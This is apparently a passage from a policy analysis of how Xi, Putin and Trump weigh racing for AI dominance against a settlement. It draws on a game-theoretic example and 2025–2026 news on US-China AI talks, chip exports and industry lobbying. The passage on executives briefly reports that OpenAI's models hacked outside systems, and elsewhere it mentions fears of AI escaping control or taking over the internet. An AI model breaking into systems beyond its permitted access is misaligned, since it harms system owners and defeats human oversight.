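| Question | Xi | Putin |
|---|---|---|
| Does he decide who holds high office? | In 2022, his allies took every other seat on the party's top committee | He picks ministers and security chiefs, and in 2024 he replaced a defence minister of almost 12 years |
| Can he purge senior officers? | By January 2026, five of the six officers on the military commission he chairs had fallen | Investigators arrested a deputy defence minister and several generals in 2024 |
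| Does he have an armed force outside the army? | Since 2018, the paramilitary police have answered only to his military commission | In 2016, he created a National Guard and put a former bodyguard in charge |

On these questions, China now looks much more like Russia than the older classification suggests.

### Staying in office

China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 in March 2018 to abolish the president's two-term limit. The presidency carries little power by itself. Xi rules as head of the party and of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and neither post had a written term limit. But his predecessor, Hu Jintao, gave up all his posts after about ten years, and the vote signalled that Xi might not. It also made retirement riskier for Xi, because nobody knows how a successor who came to power without settled rules would treat him. The next party congress, due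 in late 2027, will show whether he takes a fourth term as party leader.

In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The army's newspaper accused them of trampling on the rule that gives Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the final say. The investigations left only Xi and one general on the commission, which had seven members in 2022.

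Purges are hard to interpret, because a ruler who can dismiss his top general is powerful, but one who keeps having to do it may not feel safe. If Xi is secure, he could sign an AI settlement that hardliners disliked. If he is not, he might be like the ruler in the running example who would lose office irregularly after either defeat or a settlement, and who races with a one-in-three chance of winning.

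The danger to Putin is easier to see. The constitutional changes of 2020, which 78% of voters approved according to official figures, stopped his earlier terms from counting towards the presidential term limit. That December, he signed a law giving former presidents lifelong immunity from prosecution, but it would protect him only while his successors respected it. In March 2023, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Three months later, the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow. Putin would therefore find it hard to count on a peaceful retirement, at home or abroad.

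None of this shows that either man wants to race for AI dominance. Weeks found that personalist rulers start more disputes than leaders of civilian party regimes do, but a ruler who takes risks over territory can still be careful with a technology that might escape his control.

### What Xi says about AI

In April 2025, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials. According to state media, he told them to face up to China's shortcomings, use the whole country's resources and master advanced chips and basic software. He also said that AI brings unprecedented risks and called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep it safe and controllable.

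At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he spoke mainly about access. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He offered to help developing countries build their own AI. Later, at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community for its members.

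In Washington that September, according to Business Today, he said the United States and China, as the leading AI powers, had a responsibility to develop the technology "for good" and keep it "under human control".

Xi's speeches at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings in Shenzhen in November were about growth. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) invited foreign businesses to use China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving cars and drone delivery. A day later, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) told the region's leaders that AI was an engine of growth and urged its "broad application". He did not mention any danger from AI. But on the same day, he told Trump that their two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according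 to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Xi emphasises control when he talks to the American president and growth when he talks to investors and neighbours. He never asks China or the United States to slow down in these remarks.

### What China does

The government's spending fits the instructions Xi gave the Politburo. In 2024, it set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 it added a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. The party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, call for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and basic software. A separate programme, AI Plus, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

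These targets concern factories, shops and public services more than superintelligence. If Xi thinks of AI as a better machine tool, he may not believe there is any lasting dominance to win. In that case, he would invest heavily without seeing it as a gamble.

China also seems willing to give up some speed for independence. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China wants to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country determined to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip it could get. But Beijing may fear that Washington will cut off the supply later, as it has done with better chips, so the small number of orders does not prove that China is in no hurry.

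Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. Faster decisions would leave its officers less time to question a machine's recommendation.

"Human control" can also mean control by the Communist Party. Since 2023, public chatbots in China have had to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of test questions it should not answer, some about subverting the state. These rules give the government practice in testing models before release, which would help with other dangers. But a model could pass every political test and still help someone make a weapon, or escape its developers' control.

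### The September agreement and the missing meeting

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, the two countries held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan, 2026).

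At the end of the summit, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Americans call "super intelligence" or SI, with the next exchange by November. They would also open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

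The two governments also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would keep talking to the United States but stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

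Neither side hurried to set a date for the first meeting of the new US-China AI dialogue. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that the spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department. In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

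In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its chip controls. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that the new rules target both smuggling and Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. The United States had also signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about it, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

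Trump and Xi then met on 19 November, for the third time that year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in Lima in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the Lima understanding, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the new one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI. When asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

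UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next exchange. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published three days before that date, said only that the exchange was due in November. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the meeting took place. They may have held it quietly or postponed it.

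Even if they met, the agreement is far from a settlement, because it does not limit AI development or guarantee either country a share of the gains. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Sharing test results could also bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which would help if the more optimistic government is setting the level of risk for both. But neither country would learn from the channel whether the other had paused its most advanced work, which rivals need to know to stop together.

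The agreement also requires very little of either leader. Xi can take part without giving up any chips, models or weapons, so his participation is weak evidence about what he would accept in a real settlement.

### Why Xi might call for human control

Xi may mean what he says about AI's risks. He warned the Politburo about them in 2025, when he was instructing his own officials rather than trying to impress Americans. An official AI safety framework published that September includes the danger of people losing control of advanced systems. The party also has a selfish reason for caution. It has never tolerated an organisation it cannot control, and an AI system that escaped its developers could threaten party rule long before it threatened humanity. Xi's private stakes could therefore make him more careful than his citizens, who are unusually optimistic about AI.

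Xi may also want to help China catch up. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, though as an American official he has reasons to say so. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and she thinks Trump is Xi's best hope of doing that. A country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down. But in public Xi mostly asks for open models, free trade and shared technology, which would help China move faster without requiring the United States to slow down. A wish to catch up explains these requests better than it explains his warnings about control.

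A third possibility is that Xi is trying to impress foreign audiences. China looks responsible beside a United States that rejects international regulation, and developing countries like to hear that they will not depend on American companies. In Shenzhen, Xi told investors something different from what he told Trump, and he calls for human control while building an army that can decide faster. Both facts fit this reading, but it does not explain the Politburo session or the domestic rules that Chinese developers must spend time and money to follow.

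Xi's motives are probably mixed. He seems to want AI that the party can control, as quickly as China can build it without depending on foreigners. All three motives lead him to say much the same things.

Public statements reveal little about which of these motives a leader has, because either kind of leader can easily make them. Suppose an observer thinks Xi is equally likely to be truly cautious or to want only an advantage over the United States. If 95% of cautious leaders and 90% of opportunistic ones would call for human control in his place, hearing him do so raises the observer's confidence in his caution from 50% to 51%. Now suppose 40% of cautious leaders would admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, but only 5% of opportunistic ones would. Admitting inspectors would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 89%. Refusing them would lower it only to 39%, because even a cautious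 leader may fear spies.

Xi could sincerely want a settlement and still have a private reason to race. If he thinks China has a 40% chance of winning, he should prefer to settle whether his break-even probability is 73%, like the citizens', or 50% because victory would bring him a private reward. He would race at those odds only if his private stakes were more extreme, for example if he expected to lose his freedom or his life whether he settled or was defeated.

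His behaviour as China catches up would be better evidence of his motives. If he only wants to slow the country in the lead, he should lose interest in joint limits once China is level or ahead. If he fears losing control of AI, he should want those limits more as the systems become more capable.

### Putin and a race Russia cannot win

In September 2017, Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He went on to say, in remarks quoted much less often, that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and he promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share the technology with other countries, as it shares its nuclear technology. In 2019, he repeated the warning about a monopoly.

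Since then, Putin has talked less about ruling the world and more about protecting Russia from foreign influence. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he complained that Western AI models were biased and ignored Russian culture. At the same event two years later, he said that Russia could not depend on foreign language models, because its sovereignty and values were at stake. He ordered a task force to coordinate the development of domestic models and said that AI should add more than 11 trillion roubles to the economy by 2030. After meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said all three broadly agreed that they should monitor some uses of AI to prevent security threats, iDNES.cz reports.

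Russia has little computing power to pursue any of this. Its fastest machine on the public TOP500 list of supercomputers, which the technology company Yandex built before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ran at 21.5 petaflops, or 21.5 million billion calculations a second. The American government's El Capitan ran at 1,742 petaflops when it joined the list in 2024, about 80 times as fast. The comparison is rough because companies can leave their machines off the list, but secret Russian data centres are unlikely to close that gap while Western sanctions ban the sale of advanced chips to Russia. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone that could pick its own targets ran on a small Nvidia computer.

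Putin's own choices widened the gap. About 100,000 computer specialists left Russia in 2022, according to its digital ministry, and the country lost legal access to the best chips because it invaded Ukraine. Putin may have expected a short war and mild sanctions, but he has continued the war for almost five years even though it damages Russia's chances in AI, which he said would decide who rules the world. This suggests that he values Ukraine more than AI leadership, or that he never thought Russia could lead.

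In the running example, a ruler with almost no chance of winning would bid for dominance only if he feared a settlement much more than defeat. Putin's realistic options are to rely on China or to stop anyone else from gaining a monopoly. He has tried the first option, telling his government and Sberbank, the state bank that builds Russia's main language model, at the start of 2025 to work more closely with China on AI. Russia's nuclear weapons give him a means of pursuing the second. If he came to believe that American AI could soon disable them, he would have more reason to threaten the United States than to race against it. A settlement between Washington and Beijing might therefore have to reassure Russia too, even though Russia is not a serious competitor.

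### A conversation about living to 150

On 3 September 2025, Xi and Putin walked to a military parade in Beijing with Kim Jong Un, and a live microphone caught part of their conversation. Putin's interpreter said in Chinese that biotechnology was advancing, that people could keep having organs transplanted, and that they might even achieve immortality. Xi replied that some people predicted humans might live to 150 this century. Later that day, Putin confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject.

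The exchange is weak evidence about how either man sees his future. It was small talk between two 72-year-olds, and Xi only repeated others' predictions. Putin has shown interest beyond this exchange, since his government has made ageing research part of a national health programme, but many governments fund such research.

Even if both men believed what they said, their belief could either speed up or slow an AI race. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's work, someone with 10 years left to live would accept an extinction risk of about 39% to avoid a five-year delay that made superintelligence safe. If Xi expected to reach 150 through organ transplants alone, he would have 77 years left and would accept a risk of only about 6%. But if he thought he needed advanced AI to live that long, he would still have only 10 years left without it, and each year of delay would make him less likely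 to live the other 67.

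## The United States: a broad electorate and concentrated gains from AI

Donald Trump's party faced a free election in November 2026, a constraint Xi and Putin don't have. Polls had shown for years that most Americans wanted AI companies to be careful. Yet Trump spent that autumn rejecting limits on AI more openly than either Xi or Putin did.

### What Trump said and what the companies signed

In mid-September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called the companies' fears a hoax. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also reports that he said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

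On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the AI race would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. He also played down his interest in cooperating with China, despite the new AI incident channel. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes him as saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

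Trump still held this position on 19 November, 16 days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls super intelligence. However, he also said that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management.

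His main answer to those dangers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an independent evaluator will check that the monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board will receive the results.

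Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also puts no limit on speed or capability, so a company could keep every promise while building the most powerful model it can. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

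The administration has used much stronger powers when it wanted to. In June 2026, it blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity protections. It had to use export control law, since no federal law specifically covers AI safety. Trump therefore accepts some government control of AI. He seems to object mainly to permanent rules, which would also leave him less free to choose which companies to restrain.

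### What the industry's campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei help fund, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent over $445 million on the elections, though he has many other interests in Washington.

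Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many of them were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the competitive races in which crypto and AI committees spent money. By the morning after the election, 12 of those races had results, and the committees' side had lost nine. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

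Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned donation of another $25 million. Technology executives also need to keep their employees happy, and in this case the employees wanted more caution than Brockman did.

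Campaign spending does not guarantee that a winner will act as the donors wish. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

But donors who want to prevent regulation need much less support than those who want to pass it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so an AI law that Trump had vetoed would need another 11 senators and up to 31 more members of the House, even if every Democrat voted for it. A president needs tens of millions of votes to win office but only 34 senators to protect a veto, so a democratic leader's winning coalition can be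 very small on this one decision.

### Contracts, shares and chip sales

The federal government is also a customer and a shareholder. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling one type of chip to China. That December, Trump announced that the government would receive 25% for the more powerful H200.

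This income goes to the Treasury, not to Trump, so it does not raise his political bias in Jackson and Morelli's sense. It resembles the public claims on AI profits that some researchers recommend. But taking a quarter of the revenue gives the government a reason to allow sales of advanced chips to China, the country it says it must beat. Lau and colleagues report from licensing records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments, so the government's share has probably brought in little.

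Officials can still favour particular companies through contracts and licences. In November, Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over his relationship with a woman American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Senate Democrats want to know why Trump intervened. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. His department says it followed proper procedure in the smuggling case at issue, and the investigators have not reached a finding.

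### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

The best-documented private payments come from cryptocurrency. On 16 January 2025, four days before his father's inauguration, Eric Trump signed an agreement to sell 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million to a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The Wall Street Journal found in company documents that $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). Tahnoon is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and chairs the AI company G42, two of whose executives joined World Liberty's board.

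In May 2025, American negotiators reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Six months later, the Commerce Department gave G42 permission to buy advanced Nvidia chips, with a limit equal in computing power to 35,000 of the Blackwell model.

No one has shown that the investment influenced these decisions. In June 2026, Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee, who had an incentive to find a connection, alleged that UAE investments were followed by favourable American policies. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026) notes that their report did not establish that one was exchanged for the other. The administration also had a policy reason to approve the sales, since the UAE might otherwise have turned to Chinese suppliers.

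World Liberty's spokesman calls any link to chip policy "100% false", and the White House says Trump has no conflict of interest because his children manage his assets in a trust. Trump confirmed in November that he co-owns the company, but said he knew nothing about the investment. He answered "I don't know" when the interviewer asked whether foreign investors might think they were buying influence.

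The sums are large even for a rich president. Trump's companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty in 2025, money he shares with family members, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

Even proof that the payments had bought chips would explain little about racing. Trump's family received this money without the United States winning anything, so it gives him no reason to race. Selling chips to the Gulf also spreads computing power instead of concentrating it. The business would matter if a settlement cost him money by restricting chip exports. If settling left him 40% poorer than he would otherwise have been, his break-even win probability in the running example would fall from 0.73 to 0.50.

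A place in history would give Trump a more direct reason to want victory. Basu, a reporter, judges that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Only winning can bring that reward, and it would matter more to a president who cannot run again.

### Executives who ask for a slower pace

AI executives stand to gain more money from winning the AI race than any politician. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, at which 1% of the company would be worth $20 billion. OpenAI has sought investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If large private gains always led people to race, the heads of these companies would be the least likely people to ask for restraint.

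In July 2026, however, both companies endorsed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated that they agreed.

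David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, suspects a selfish motive. He said Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. He also pointed out that AI companies could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and told those who were worried to slow down without waiting for permission.

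Some of this is plausible. A joint slowdown could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began, and warnings about a dangerously powerful product may impress investors. But the main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most small companies would be exempt, so the bill would be a poor way to hold them back, though a newcomer would face its rules once it crossed that threshold.

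The companies' actions are mixed. OpenAI halted the release of a new model on 28 September and said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. The next day, it announced products designed to act more independently. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Brockman had also paid for a campaign against strict regulation. Amodei's donations are better evidence of sincerity than his essay, because they support candidates who want rules that would bind his own company.

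Sacks also overlooks the competition when he advises companies to slow down on their own, since a company may be willing to stop only if its rivals do. Huang's position is different because Nvidia sells chips to many of the competitors and earns more when they all spend more, whoever wins. He has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown.

### Gain, confidence or fear of China

Trump's behaviour could reflect private gain, confidence that the United States will win, or a sincere belief that a Chinese victory would be worse for Americans than the dangers of racing.

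Confidence that the United States will beat China is the explanation that best fits Trump's own words. It also fits selectorate theory, which predicts that democracies invest heavily in contests they expect to win. The citizens in the running example would race too if they had an 85% chance of winning, but only if the chance of extinction was below 1.5%. A president would therefore also have to think that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, and Trump has said that robots will not take over the world. If he believes this and expects to win, he needs no private reward to reject a settlement, though he could still be badly wrong about the risk.

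Fear of a Chinese victory is harder to reconcile with what the president says, because someone who dreads losing should usually be more willing to settle. If defeat would leave Americans no richer than they are today, their break-even win probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.92. With an 80% chance of winning, they would settle if they trusted the agreement, but they would race if they saw more than a 13% chance that China would break it and win. A president with this fear should care a great deal about inspections. He should also hesitate to sell China advanced chips, unless he thinks the sales will keep China dependent on American technology.

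In February 2026, the administration told the leader of Utah's Senate that an AI bill by a Republican, Doug Fiefia, was "unfixable", and the bill died. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Writing such reports would be unlikely to make the United States lose the AI race to China. Donors' wishes could explain the administration's opposition, but so could a general dislike of regulation or the industry's complaint that dozens of different state laws are expensive to follow.

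Voters and legislators have resisted the president more successfully on state laws than on federal policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although an industry group had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator in his party's primary with almost 70% of the vote.

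We can't tell from the midterm results which explanation is right. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, but many were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Trump's refusal to change course afterwards suggests that he was not opposing limits to win votes, but he might have acted the same way for any of the three reasons.

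His response to new circumstances would be more informative.

| If this happened | Private gain | Confidence of winning | Fear of a Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| China caught up | He still refuses a settlement that would cost him money or glory | He becomes more willing to negotiate | He negotiates if he can check that China complies |
| China offered thorough inspections while still behind | He refuses if the deal would cost him money or glory | He refuses, because he expects to win anyway | He takes the offer seriously |
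| Congress turned the accord's promises into law | He vetoes the law if his donors object | He can sign it, because the American lead is safe | He signs it if it does not slow American companies much |

The law is the easiest of these to test, because the accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations. A veto would be hard to blame on China, because the companies have already promised to do what the law would require. It would not prove that Trump was protecting donors, though, since he might simply dislike regulation.

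Documents could provide more direct evidence about private gain. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027, and Senator Richard Blumenthal has given World Liberty until 4 January to hand over its records, according to IBTimes UK's *'Every President Has Had This Problem'*. Messages connecting the investment to the chip approvals would greatly strengthen the case that money influenced AI policy. Finding none would weaken that case, but it would reveal little about how much Trump wants to be remembered as the president who won the AI race.
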